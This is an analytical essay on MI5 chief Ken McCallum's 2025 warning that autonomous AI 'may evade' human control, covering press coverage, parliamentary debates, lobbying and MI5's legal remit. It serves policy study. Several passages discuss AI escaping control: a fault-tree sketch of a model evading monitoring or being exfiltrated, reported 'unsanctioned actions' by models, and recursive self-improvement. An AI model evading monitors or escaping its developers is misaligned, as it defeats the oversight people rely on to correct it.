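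Official forecasts had moved less than this might suggest. The October 2023 assessment rated it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC gave the same rating to fully automated advanced attacks by 2027. The two judgements differ somewhat in scope, and hacking is only one of the skills that matter. Still, British analysts had given the same rating for a date two years later, so these judgements don't suggest that a sudden change in the official forecast prompted McCallum to speak.

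The remaining explanation is that MI5 changed its view, either of the risk or of whether the risk was its business. The second seems more likely. The prime minister had described the danger in October 2023, and the director of GCHQ told the BBC after the Bletchley summit that AI could create new risks as well as amplify old ones, so McCallum probably already knew about it. In his 2024 speech he had said that MI5 must judge how much effort to spend on immediate threats and how much on "next year's menaces". By 2025 he apparently thought that some of the effort spent on future threats should go to autonomous AI, and that the public should know.

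## How did the press report the warning?

Most reports of McCallum's speech on 16 October 2025 were about China, Russia, Iran and terrorism, and several did not mention AI. Two news agencies, the Press Association and Reuters, wrote separate stories about the AI passage. Other outlets gave AI a sentence or two, and often left out the warning that it might evade human control.

### China was the main story

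The speech came during a political row over a failed spy prosecution. In September, prosecutors had dropped charges against Christopher Cash, a former parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic, saying the government had not given them the evidence they needed to show that Britain considered China a threat to national security. Both men denied spying. The government's opponents accused the prime minister, Keir Starmer, of letting the case collapse to stay on good terms with Beijing, which he denied.

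The row was still growing when McCallum spoke. The Independent's *MI5 chief piles pressure on Keir Starmer over spy crisis* (Mitchell, Cooke and Doherty, 2025) reported that the government had published three witness statements from the case the night before, and that a parliamentary committee had since announced an inquiry. McCallum had reportedly changed his speech to take account of the case and the recent attack on a Manchester synagogue, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*.

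Much of the news about China came from McCallum's answers to reporters after the speech. He told them that Chinese state actors threatened national security "every day" and that he was "frustrated" when prosecutions did not go ahead. Neither remark is in MI5's text of the speech. The BBC used the second in its headline, *MI5 chief 'frustrated' over collapse of China spy case*. The agencies and broadcasters quoted only his prepared words on AI, so he probably said little about it in his answers.

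Reuters split its coverage into three stories. AL-Monitor's *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025) reprints the main one, on hostile states and terrorism. Holden's *MI5 chief frustrated by collapse of UK China spying case* covered the failed prosecution, and the third story was about AI. The Press Association also kept AI separate, and The Independent's *MI5 faces ‘new era’ tackling terrorism and rise in state threats* (2025) doesn't mention it. News agencies sell their stories to other outlets, which pick the ones they want, so an editor could easily run the main report without the one on AI.

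Broadcasters made similar choices. CNN's report, *'A new era'* (Paton Walsh, 2025), opened with the 35% rise in the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats. GB News led with China, gave the same figure and did not mention AI.

The Times, the Telegraph, the Financial Times and the main technology sites do not appear to have run a separate story on the AI passage, although a short item behind a paywall would be easy to miss. The Financial Times did cover the spy case, and Ken Macdonald, a former director of public prosecutions, told the paper that the witness statements were "more than adequate" for a prosecution.

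### The two stories about AI

The Press Association published the fullest account, which LBC and the Independent ran under the headline "MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI". The Press Association quoted nearly everything McCallum had said about autonomous AI, including his remarks about hype, Hollywood and being a tech optimist. It left out the use of AI by terrorists, hostile states and MI5 itself.

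The news agency opened its report by saying that British spies had "begun work on tackling" the potential risk from "rogue" AI systems. This went a little further than McCallum had. "Begun work" is a fair reading of "We're on the case", but the agency cut that phrase from its quotation, so readers could not see the basis for it. "Tackling" is too strong, since McCallum had promised only to scope out the risk.

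McCallum did not use the words "rogue" or "out-of-control" in the speech. "Out-of-control" is closer to what he meant, because it describes a system that people can no longer control. "Rogue" suggests a machine that has turned on its owners, and he had been careful to allow that AI could cause harm without ill will. But AI researchers also use "rogue", and reporters need a short word for what McCallum described in fifteen words.

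The Western Daily Press's *MI5 looking at risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) has the same opening sentence, but its headline omits the word "potential", perhaps because a printed page has less room. The omission changes the meaning little, though it makes the headline sound more like a description of the present.

Reuters made McCallum's disclaimer central to its AI story. *UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom* (Holden, 2025) states both the warning and the denial of doom in its first sentence. Holden wrote that AI systems acting without human control "could one day pose a security threat". The paraphrase is careful, because "could one day" keeps both McCallum's uncertainty and his vagueness about timing. The headline, as Insurance Journal ran it, also included the disclaimer.

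In his second paragraph, Holden cited a comparison to *The Terminator* by unnamed "tech leaders". It comes before any quotation from McCallum, so a hurried reader could take it for part of the speech. The film is also a poor match for the warning, which did not depend on a machine with hostile aims. McCallum had mentioned Hollywood himself, though, and readers may want to know which films he had in mind.

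Holden made two other cuts, both marked with ellipses. One removed the "tech optimist" sentence. The other removed the mention of GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, leaving MI5 as the only organisation in the quotation.

### AI in a sentence or two

The Associated Press, the American news agency, led with China. Lawless (2025), in *UK's MI5 chief calls China a security threat as officials trade blame*, mentioned AI only in her last three sentences, under the subheading "AI risks", where most of the text is about terrorism. She reported that MI5 was looking at "potential threats from out-of-control AI", then quoted McCallum's closing remarks about harm without intent. She left out his references to Hollywood, hype and optimism, but kept his claim and the qualifier "potential".

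The Washington Times (2025) used AI to help turn Lawless's report into a list of key facts. The last one omits "out-of-control" and mentions "potential threats from artificial intelligence", so a reader could think McCallum was talking about deepfakes or automated hacking.

CNN's Paton Walsh kept McCallum's caution about hype, his mention of AI's benefits and his line about Hollywood, but dropped the sentence on autonomous systems that all three qualified. In his version, McCallum describes terrorists' use of AI and then denies that he is forecasting a Hollywood film. The denial makes little sense there, because using a chatbot to study a target is not much like a film plot. Paton Walsh also wrote that McCallum saw real benefits "in threat detection", though McCallum had not limited the benefits to that.

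The BBC's article devoted 28 of its roughly 800 words to AI. It reported that McCallum thought AI brought "immense benefits" but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. He had called the benefits "real", not "immense", and the BBC did not explain what kind of harm he meant. Most readers would probably have thought of criminals and terrorists, since the rest of the article was about them.

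Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update* (2025) has more detail on AI than the BBC's report, but only about terrorists' misuse of it and MI5's use of it to search images and messages. That focus may suit the trade magazine's readers, who work in counter-terrorism, but the article omits McCallum's warning that autonomous AI could evade human control even without terrorists involved.

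### From "may evade" to "can escape"

The clearest change of meaning was in a headline from the English edition of the Greek news site Protothema, *Warning from British intelligence on AI* (2025), which continues "It can escape human oversight and control". McCallum had said only that such systems "may evade" control, whereas "can escape" sounds as if AI can already do this.

The error in the headline looks accidental. The article below it still has "may escape", and the text is close to the Reuters story but badly garbled. *The Terminator* has become "the Extremist film series", "scope out the next frontier" has become "overcome the next frontier", and McCallum's name has two misspellings. Someone, or some software, probably translated the story into Greek and back into English. The Greek word *borei* can mean either "can" or "may", which would explain the headline.

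AI Democratic Governance's summary, *MI5 Warning on Autonomous AI Threats* (2026), changes the subject of the warning. It opens with the security implications of increasingly autonomous AI, "including their potential use by hostile states and non-state actors". McCallum had kept the use of AI by such actors separate from the risk of autonomous AI evading human control, but the summary presents autonomous AI as a weapon for others to use.

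The website lists systems operating beyond meaningful human control last of its four points, after cyber attacks, espionage and the pace of AI progress. The order matters because catching hostile states' spies and hackers would not help against an AI system that escapes a well-meaning company's control.

Daily UK's *UK Intelligence Chief Warns of Rising Threats from Russia, Iran* (2025) is unreliable. It quotes McCallum calling AI "a double-edged sword" that helps "malicious actors" make deepfakes and automate hacking. Neither those words nor the site's other quotations appear in MI5's text of the speech. He could have said some of them in answer to questions, but the site also says he ended the speech by talking about the resilience of the British people, which he did not. He closed with a tribute to MI5's staff and a line from the funeral of Stella Rimington, a former head of the service.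 Anyone who relied on this page would think McCallum was concerned only about the misuse of AI.

### How accurate was the coverage?

The table sets the headlines beside what was left of the AI passage in each report.

| Report | Headline | Did it mention AI evading control? | Which hedges survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press Association, in LBC | "MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI" | Yes | All the main ones |
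| Reuters, by Holden | "UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom" | Yes | All except his optimism |
| Associated Press, by Lawless | "UK's MI5 chief calls China a security threat…" | Yes, briefly | "Potential"; AI may never "mean" harm |
| CNN, by Paton Walsh | "UK facing rising threats from state actors as well as terrorists…" | No | Hype, Hollywood, benefits; AI may never "mean" harm |
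| BBC | "MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief" | No | Benefits |
| Protothema | "…It can escape human oversight and control" | Yes | Most, but only below the headline |

The established news organisations were mostly accurate. None reported that an AI system had escaped or was about to, and the two agencies that wrote full stories on AI quoted enough of the speech for readers to judge it themselves. Their wording was no worse on AI than on other subjects. For example, Lawless wrote that more than 20 Iran-backed plots had been "disrupted", when McCallum had said only that MI5 had "tracked" them. That is arguably a bigger change than calling an AI system "rogue".

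The more common fault was leaving the AI warning out of the main story, though there is a good case for doing so. A reporter with 800 words cannot cover everything in a long speech and the questions that followed, and McCallum had given no incident or figure on autonomous AI. The spy case was an ongoing dispute about whether the government had let a prosecution fail, so it was reasonable to lead with it.

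Hedges also take up space. McCallum used 34 words to warn against hype, rule out a Hollywood forecast and describe himself as an optimist, more than twice as many as he used to describe the risk. A short report has to cut some of them, and the "tech optimist" remark is a sensible one to cut because it describes his general attitude to technology rather than how likely the danger is.

Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out what kind of danger McCallum meant. Lawless stated the essential point, with a hedge, in a 14-word sentence, half the length of the BBC's. Paton Walsh included several of McCallum's reassurances but left out the claim they were about. The BBC and CNN reports each needed only one clause about AI systems that might evade human control.

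Someone who read only the headlines that day would probably have learned that MI5 was worried about China, Russia, Iran and terrorism, which took up most of the speech, but not that McCallum had mentioned AI. The Press Association's headline gave roughly the right idea, though it may have exaggerated how much MI5 was already doing. The Reuters headline indicated that he saw some danger less extreme than those in disaster films, but not what it was. Only Protothema's headline would have led readers to believe that British intelligence thought AI could already escape human control.

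## How did AI safety commentators and Parliament read it?

Campaigners who worry about loss of control seem to have said very little about McCallum's speech at the time, though they rarely hear the head of a security service say that the subject deserves his officers' time. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligent AI (hypothetical systems that would outdo humans at every mental task), does not appear to have commented on it then. PauseAI, which wants a halt to work on the most powerful models, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, do not appear to have done so either.

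In the fortnight from 31 October, ControlAI (2025) quoted Elon Musk, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the American senator Bernie Sanders and executives at OpenAI and Microsoft in its social media posts, but not McCallum. It was also promoting a public call to ban superintelligence, which had passed 100,000 signatures by 10 November. McCallum's hedged remark that systems "may" evade control probably seemed mild beside a Microsoft executive's statement that some kinds of AI should never be built.

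One small website, AI Democratic Governance, did draw a political conclusion. It wrote that, with the intelligence services now warning about AI, the absence of binding safety law was "even more striking", though McCallum had not mentioned any such law.

### The first questions to ministers

Parliament took more interest. On 22 October, six days after the speech, a member of the House of Lords asked the Home Office what it made of McCallum's remarks and what it was doing about autonomous AI. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson replied in writing that, as McCallum had noted, AI strengthened national security "but its misuse or loss of control poses serious risks". His reply appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

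That is firmer than anything McCallum said about loss of control, which he had called a potential future risk. The change was more likely loose drafting than a deliberate hardening of the official view, even though it came from MI5's parent department. Hanson's answer uses the AI Security Institute's old name in one paragraph and its new name in another, which suggests that officials put it together from existing text.

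In December an MP asked the technology secretary about mitigating "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems", using McCallum's phrase without naming him. In another exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention", but he did not attribute the concern to MI5.

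On 10 December, a week before Narayan's reply, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025), the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened the debate and thanked two people from PauseAI for their help. He spoke at length about AI escaping human control and quoted Hinton and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He did not quote McCallum, whose warning was evidently not yet a standard part of the campaigners' case.

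### The Lords debate of 8 January 2026

McCallum's warning became more prominent when Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, put it in the title of a debate. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", given the warning, and quoted the key phrase in full, including the words "potential future".

The House of Lords Library's briefing for the peers taking part reproduced almost all of what McCallum had said about autonomous AI, including his remarks on hype and Hollywood, so readers could see how cautious he had been. The Library added that experts agreed AI systems could not undermine human control at the time, but disagreed about when, if ever, the risk would become significant.

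The briefing also set out what outside organisations wanted:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed compulsory testing of general-purpose AI before release, and powers for regulators to step in when a model poses a serious risk.
- RAND, an American research organisation working on a commission from the British government, recommended an agreed definition of loss of control, so that people could recognise a case, and plans for containing one.
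- The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wanted autonomous AI kept out of critical services such as energy and water. It also suggested making cloud computing companies liable for escaped AI systems running on their machines.
- ControlAI wanted regulation of the most powerful systems and a ban on developing superintelligence.

The first three had published their proposals before McCallum spoke, so the proposals were not reactions to him. RAND's report came out in July 2025, which means the government was already paying for work on loss of control emergencies before he mentioned the subject in public.

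Fairfax's debate was a question for short debate, which Lords Whips scheduled for an hour in Grand Committee, away from the main chamber. In this kind of debate, a member asks a question, others make short speeches, and a minister replies. There is no motion to vote on, so the peers could not pass a law, order an inquiry or oblige the government to act. But they could make a minister state the government's position in public, where others could quote it later.

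Twelve peers spoke before the minister, most for about three minutes. The table lists their main requests, drawn from the full text in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026).

| Speaker | Party or group | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax | Conservative | Recognition of superintelligence as an extinction threat; a ban on developing it in the UK; an international ban |
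| Lord Colgrain | Conservative | A clear plan for regulation that does not impede growth |
| Baroness Kidron | Crossbench | British control over AI in defence, policing and health; more power for the AI Security Institute |
| Baroness Foster | Non-affiliated | The government's risk analysis and action plan; common rules between countries |
| Lord Goldsmith | Conservative | A ban on superintelligence until people know how to control it |
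| Baroness Bennett | Green | Attention to what happens when AI-dependent services lose power or data |
| Baroness Browning | Conservative | A timetable |
| Baroness Cass | Crossbench | Legislation |
| Baroness Ritchie | Labour | An update on regulation; the government's view on whether a technical solution exists |
| Baroness Harding | Conservative | A public inquiry into what AI ought to do |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | Binding legislation |
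| Viscount Camrose | Conservative | An agreed definition of artificial general intelligence; British leadership on global standards |

Speakers most often asked for binding rules. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and speakers from several parties complained that no bill had appeared. Colgrain objected on commercial grounds, saying companies had to prepare for possibly strict rules without knowing what they would be.

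Harding had the most distinctive idea. She thought a group of philosophers and social scientists could decide what AI should be allowed to do before anyone could build it. She said the AI Security Institute studied only what models do now. Her precedent was the committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock that examined human embryo research from 1982 to 1984. It proposed that scientists should not keep embryos for longer than 14 days, when nobody could yet keep one alive for more than a couple of days, and the rule lasted forty years.

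### What the speakers did with McCallum's words

Fairfax called the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". When he quoted McCallum in his speech, he left out "potential future", although his own question had included those words. He kept "may", so the quotation was still tentative, but it no longer described the risk as a future one.

He then quickly turned to extinction, saying that McCallum's warning only followed those of Nobel laureates, scientists and company bosses who had called for action on "the risk of extinction from AI". He told the peers that a superintelligent system would not let people switch it off. He recommended *Ex Machina*, a film in which an AI does this, although McCallum had been careful to distinguish his warning from film plots.

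Three other peers mentioned McCallum before the minister replied. Foster applied McCallum's remark about recklessness to superintelligent AI. Harding, speaking about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work), said that even the head of MI5 feared the technology could get out of control. Camrose, a former AI minister, took the warning as a sign of how fast the field was moving. All four speakers used it in arguments about superintelligence or general intelligence, though McCallum had mentioned neither.

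The difference matters because an AI system does not have to be superintelligent to get out of control. McCallum's description would cover a fairly ordinary program that escaped its engineers' control, but Fairfax's ban would not.

McCallum had said "We're on the case", and the hour-long debate on his warning was an obvious chance to find out what MI5 was doing. Nobody asked, and the debate produced no information about it.

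### ControlAI's campaign

Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, and Ritchie mentioned briefings from its advisers. Goldsmith and Camrose had both signed the organisation's campaign statement, which acknowledges a risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation. This lobbying was open and ordinary, but Fairfax, Goldsmith and Ritchie all cited the same 2023 statement on extinction, which is not evidence that the three peers reached the same view independently.

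The campaign predates McCallum's warning, and its growth is hard to attribute to him. ControlAI counted more than 85 supporters among British politicians on 3 November 2025 and 90 by 11 November. The Lords Library put the figure at over 100 in December. In *Fighting to keep humanity in control*, ControlAI says it has written an AI bill and presented it to the prime minister's office.

By July 2026 the coalition had more than 125 members, according to the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had joined it. That is still a small minority of Parliament. Sobel announced in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that he would table a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence on British soil. He admitted that the bill alone might not lead to an international agreement, but thought it would force the government to face the problem. He had already proposed an amendment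 to a cyber security bill that would give the government a "kill switch" for dangerous AI.

Sobel wrote of superintelligent systems' "capacity to evade human oversight and control". Des Browne, a former defence secretary, used nearly the same words in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 article for the defence think tank RUSI. Neither man named McCallum. They may have taken the phrase from him, directly or through other campaigners, but it is common enough in discussions of AI that they could have found it elsewhere. Both articles leave out McCallum's cautious "may", and both are again about superintelligence.

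### The government's answer

Lord Leong, who replied for the government on 8 January, described the warning more soberly than Fairfax had. He said it "focused on responsibility" and was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios". He accepted that advanced AI was now relevant to national security, and said AI systems must work at a scale and speed that people could control.

He cited the AI Security Institute as his main evidence of action. It had tested more than 30 advanced models, and companies were using the findings to improve their safeguards. The Alignment Project, a research programme, would distribute up to £15 million for work on keeping AI systems controllable as they became more powerful. He also said that some experts expected artificial general intelligence by 2030 and that the government was preparing for possible rapid progress.

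Leong neither accepted nor expressly refused any of Fairfax's three requests. He repeated the government's existing policy of regulating most AI "at the point of use". Under this policy, for example, the medicines regulator checks an AI tool that doctors use, but no regulator licenses the general model it is built on.

Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether that gave the developers of general AI "a free pass". This was the most important exchange of the debate, because loss of control could begin inside the company that builds a model, before a rule covering only the point of use would apply. Leong said the government was still deciding at which level to regulate, and that he personally thought one bill covering everything would be very difficult. He promised to write to Kidron, who had pressed him on related points.

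Much of the rest of his speech was about growth, including £500 million for British AI companies and a plan to train 7.5 million workers. He closed by saying the real danger was "failing to think enough". McCallum had argued much the same, but it is a modest position for a government, which can legislate.

Peers raised the matter again on 26 January, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, quoted McCallum's phrase, including its caveats, and urged ministers to start talking to other countries about safety controls. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records the reply from the minister, Baroness Lloyd. She agreed that international collaboration was critical, but described work already under way. She also responded to Hunt's quotation from the AI Security Institute about a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", but did not mention MI5.

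Three days later Hunt opened a longer debate on an international moratorium on the development of superintelligence. No speaker mentioned McCallum. Hunt pointed out that hostile countries had agreed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

Opponents concentrated on enforcement. One peer argued in the debate that a secret AI project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear one. If Britain and its allies stopped alone, he said, North Korea or al-Qaeda might develop the technology first. That is a serious objection to a one-sided halt, but Hunt had asked for an international agreement. Such an agreement would still need some way to catch cheats, and Hunt's comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't provide one, since nuclear inspectors have uranium plants to look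 for. The minister did not commit the government to a moratorium or a bill.

### Does the warning support a policy?

Fairfax and Leong both accepted the warning as genuine, but Fairfax saw it as official support for treating loss of control as an emergency, while Leong saw it as a call for responsible preparation, which the government was already carrying out.

The speech supports Fairfax on one point, that McCallum treated loss of control as a matter for the security services rather than as a passing comment on technology. He raised it in a speech about threats to the country and connected it with the defence of the realm. Near the end, he praised his staff for managing "to anticipate the next generation of threats and risks".

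But he went no further than saying that the risk needed study. To get from there to a ban on superintelligence, Fairfax needed several more claims:

1. Companies will probably build superintelligent AI soon.
2. Nobody will know how to control it.
3. Losing control of it could kill everyone.
4. A ban would work, and would be better than alternatives such as compulsory testing.

McCallum did not make these claims. Each may be true, and Fairfax cited AI scientists and company bosses for some of them, but they do not have MI5's authority behind them. The speech does contradict the view that the state can safely ignore the subject. It is compatible with a ban, licensing, compulsory testing, or research alone.

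Leong's reading is closer to the text, but his side could also make too much of McCallum's silence about regulation, which is not evidence that he thought regulation unnecessary. In the same speech, he said that policy choices on China were "for government, informed by expert security advice" (MI5). If he took the same view of AI, he would have kept quiet about new laws whether or not he wanted them.

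### The sceptics

Some people think warnings like this distract from the harm AI is already doing. Bennett came closest to saying so on 8 January. She said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI, and that a growing number of experts doubted language models could ever reach it. She preferred to talk about Berlin, where 45,000 households had just lost power, and about a Northumberland trial of AI flood prediction, which is no help if the electricity or the data fails.

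Her doubts about human-level AI do not rebut McCallum's warning, which did not depend on AI reaching that level. Her point about resilience is good and applies to both dangers. A hospital that can keep working without its computer network is better prepared for a power cut and for an AI system that has got into the network and cannot be removed.

Kidron made a different criticism. She argued that AI would escape human control because people had built systems that left nobody responsible, hid what was going on and gave no one the chance to "intervene in time", not because it suddenly became clever. She cited a £240 million Ministry of Defence contract, awarded that week to the American company Palantir, as an example of the wider problem. She worried that Britain was coming to depend on foreign technology that it could neither inspect nor give up. Her argument is close to what the Lords Library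 calls passive loss of control. McCallum's word "evade" suggests something more active, but he did not say how control might fail, and MI5 could take the kind of failure she described just as seriously.

The Lords Library also directed peers to a 2023 article in *The Economist* by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others, who thought fears about AI's existential risk were overdone. Their view challenges Fairfax more than it does McCallum, who had made no claim about human extinction.

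The debate on the warning also covered present harms, which suggests the warning had not crowded them out. Foster spoke about AI teddy bears and about young people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. Leong said ministers were considering what more they could do about chatbots, and reminded peers that Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of their revenue. He named no comparable penalty for a developer that loses control of a model. British policy addressed that risk by funding research rather than by giving a regulator the power to punish developers.

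Events since the debate also mean that the subject is no longer only about future harms. In August 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, described recent incidents in which advanced models had carried out "unsanctioned actions" on the open internet, as the UK Defence Journal reported. Sceptics can still dispute how serious those incidents were.

Another suspicion is that security agencies benefit from public fear, which can bring them money and powers. No one made this charge against MI5 in the January debate. The passage gives it little support, since McCallum asked for neither money nor powers and warned his audience against scaremongering. The speech could still have been meant to make a later request easier, and MI5 did announce a new AI unit a year afterwards. But an agency that saw a real danger coming would also have warned first and set up a unit later, so the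 sequence does not show which explanation is right.

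## Why would a counter-intelligence service raise loss of control?

McCallum said his audience would expect MI5 to be thinking about autonomous AI. He did not explain why they should expect this of a service that catches spies and terrorists, when the people who best understand these systems work for AI companies and the AI Security Institute.

There are five plausible explanations. More than one can be true, but the evidence for them is uneven. From best to worst supported, they are:

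1. MI5's job includes preparing for dangers that have not arrived yet. McCallum came closest to giving this reason himself.
2. The government had come to treat loss of control as a national security matter, which made it partly MI5's business.
3. The law tells MI5 to protect national security, apparently whatever the source of the threat.
4. MI5 is good at finding people who hide their aims, and some of that skill might carry over to AI.
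5. MI5 could gain money, standing or recruits from a new threat.

The order is a judgement, because MI5 does not appear to have published anything about how the passage came to be in the speech.

### Looking ahead

McCallum talked about the future, promised little and claimed no special knowledge, as the head of MI5 probably would if the service simply wanted to prepare early. Near the end of the speech, he said Britain's security organisations manage to detect threats that people try hard to conceal, get ahead of them in time, and "lift our gaze" to the next generation of threats. His warning about AI is the obvious example of the last of these, because it was the only part of the speech about a danger that had not yet appeared.

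MI5's *Purpose and Values* similarly describes the service's mission as keeping the country safe "both now and in the future". This is weak evidence, since most organisations would say they care about the future.

Better evidence comes from GCHQ. Anne Keast-Butler, its director, gave her first interview in the post to the BBC after attending the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Her two main concerns were that AI would amplify existing problems, such as cyber attacks and images of child abuse, and that its effects were uncertain, even to GCHQ with all its technology. People disagreed about whether AI would "end the world or be the best opportunity ever", she said, and "the truth is none of us really know".

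Keast-Butler concluded that "when you don't know, you should plan for the worst". McCallum reasoned similarly two years later, when he offered no probability but thought it reckless to do nothing. They also described themselves in similar terms, she as an "AI optimist" and he as a "tech optimist". She had spent most of her career in MI5, so both may have learned to reason this way there. But Sunak had made a similar argument shortly before her interview, and any official facing an uncertain danger might naturally make it.

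Keast-Butler added that if you plan for the worst, "the outcomes are only better". This overstates the case for planning, because it ignores what else the planners could have been doing. MI5 had recently faced that trade-off. MCAC's *MI5 forced to 'pare back' counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024), a page from an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland, reports on a recorded interview with McCallum that *The Times* had obtained. He said that aggression by hostile states had forced "uncomfortable choices" about MI5's "finite" resources, including cuts to some counter-terrorism work.

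In the same interview, he said Britain had had a "20- to 30-year holiday" from serious conflict between sophisticated states, and that the holiday was over. That experience may have left him wary of responding late to the next big change, but this is an inference, as he did not mention AI in the reported remarks.

McCallum's attention to a future risk is more significant because MI5 is under pressure. He didn't say how many staff were involved, which makes it harder to judge how significant it is. "Scope out" could describe a large project or two analysts reading about the subject.

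The main weakness of this explanation is that it isn't specific to AI. A severe solar storm could also do great damage in the years ahead, but MI5's head does not warn about one in his threat updates. Something else must explain why this particular danger became a concern for the security services.

### A security matter for the whole government

The AI Security Institute's change of name in February 2025 is part of the answer. It came between McCallum's 2024 speech, which did not mention danger from AI, and his 2025 speech. The name change alone proves little, but the institute's research agenda shows how it thinks about loss of control.

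The AI Security Institute concentrates on six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning research that can produce either a medicine or a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- the resilience of society
- AI that manipulates people

The institute put autonomous systems on the same list as hacking and weapons research because all of them could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security. The government's 2023 assessment had defined a threat as involving "an actor with intent". The institute's test doesn't require one, so an AI system that nobody meant to misuse can qualify.

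McCallum named MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute in one sentence, presenting the risk as a shared problem, as we would expect if this shift explains the warning. His wording also resembles that of the institute, which studies whether models can "subvert" the measures that control them and whether they might try "to permanently circumvent human control". But such phrases are common among AI researchers, so McCallum or his speechwriters could easily have found them elsewhere.

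The three organisations have different strengths. The institute can test a model, but as a research body it cannot bug or search a house. MI5 can apply for a warrant to do either. If the institute discovered that a model could copy itself out of its developer's computers, investigators would have to find out whether a copy was already running in a rented data centre and whether an employee had helped it.

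The institute's methods suggest another way for MI5 to contribute. Its researchers use fault tree analysis, a technique from the nuclear and aviation industries that starts with a disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. For a model to escape from a company, for example, it might have to attempt the escape, monitoring software would have to miss the attempt, and the network would have to let it out. Alternatively, a member of staff could carry it out on a disk. MI5 knows far more than most AI researchers about how often trusted employees do this. The agenda says the institute works with the "national security community" but does not name MI5, so this role for MI5 is a guess.

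Officials outside MI5 have since expressed the same concern. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told an international conference in Qatar that the world needed safeguards so that AI does not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control" it. She thought this was urgent because of "imminent recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had given a similar warning that week.

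Their statements count against any explanation that applies only to MI5. They are weaker evidence about what McCallum was thinking in 2025, because AI advanced a great deal in the fourteen months between his speech and their statements. In the speech, he mentioned MI6 as an organisation that could benefit from AI, but left it out of the sentence about who should be thinking about the danger.

This account also does not explain why McCallum gave the warning when the head of the AI Security Institute could have. The simplest explanation is that he was due to give a speech that security correspondents attend.

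### What the law allows

MI5 cannot take up any subject that interests it. Section 1 of the *Security Service Act 1989* gives it three functions:

- It protects national security and, "in particular", protects it against espionage, terrorism and sabotage, the activities of agents of foreign powers, and actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy by political, industrial or violent means.
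- It safeguards the UK's economic well-being against threats from "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands".
- It supports the police and other law enforcement agencies in preventing and detecting serious crime.

The named threats all come from people. If the Russian intelligence services sent an AI system to break into the Treasury's computers, MI5 could treat it as espionage without legal difficulty. The law is harder to apply if a well-meaning company accidentally loses control of a system it built, and the system then damages something important. MI5 would have no spy, terrorist or saboteur to investigate, so its role would depend on its general duty to protect national security, and on the words "in particular", which suggest that the named threats are not the only ones covered.

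MPs argued about these words on 17 January 1989, when the bill was going through Parliament (Hansard, 1989). Robert Maclennan, an opposition MP, proposed deleting "in particular" to make the government explain why it was there. He took the phrase to suggest that MI5 would protect national security in ways beyond those on the list, and he could not see the point of a list if the scope was meant to be so wide.

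Richard Shepherd, a Conservative, wanted to replace the government's wording with a closed definition of threats to national security. It covered espionage and sabotage, secret or threatening activity by foreign agents, serious political violence, and efforts to destroy parliamentary democracy. These are all things that people do, so an AI system that escaped by accident would have fallen outside the definition, however much damage it did.

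Shepherd had good reasons for wanting a narrow law. MPs had learned that MI5 had tapped the telephones of trade union leaders and members of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and he thought officers with a clear mandate would be less likely to intrude on lawful politics. A mandate loose enough to cover unforeseen threats is also easier to abuse.

The government kept its wording, and the reason Home Secretary Douglas Hurd gave on 23 January (Hansard, *Security Service Bill*) supports the broad reading. He wanted MI5 to be able to help protect the country in any way that was "clearly necessary", and thought it would be a mistake to make the law too rigid. He was deliberately leaving room for what he could not predict, though he was certainly not thinking of autonomous AI.

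Hurd also gave an assurance that MI5 would have no power to take an interest in any person, organisation, "activity or enterprise" that presented no threat. Jack Straw, a later Home Secretary, quoted it, according to Julian Lewis' *Intelligence Services Subversion*, a page on a Conservative MP's website. By that standard, MI5 could not investigate an AI company merely because its models were powerful. But Hurd's wording also implies that an activity or enterprise, as well as a person, can present a threat.

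The Act refers to the actions or intentions of "persons" when it defines MI5's economic function, but not when it sets out the general duty to protect national security. If ministers had wanted to confine that duty to threats from people, they could have used the same word there. No court appears to have ruled on how the Act applies to AI, so this is only an argument about how a judge might read it.

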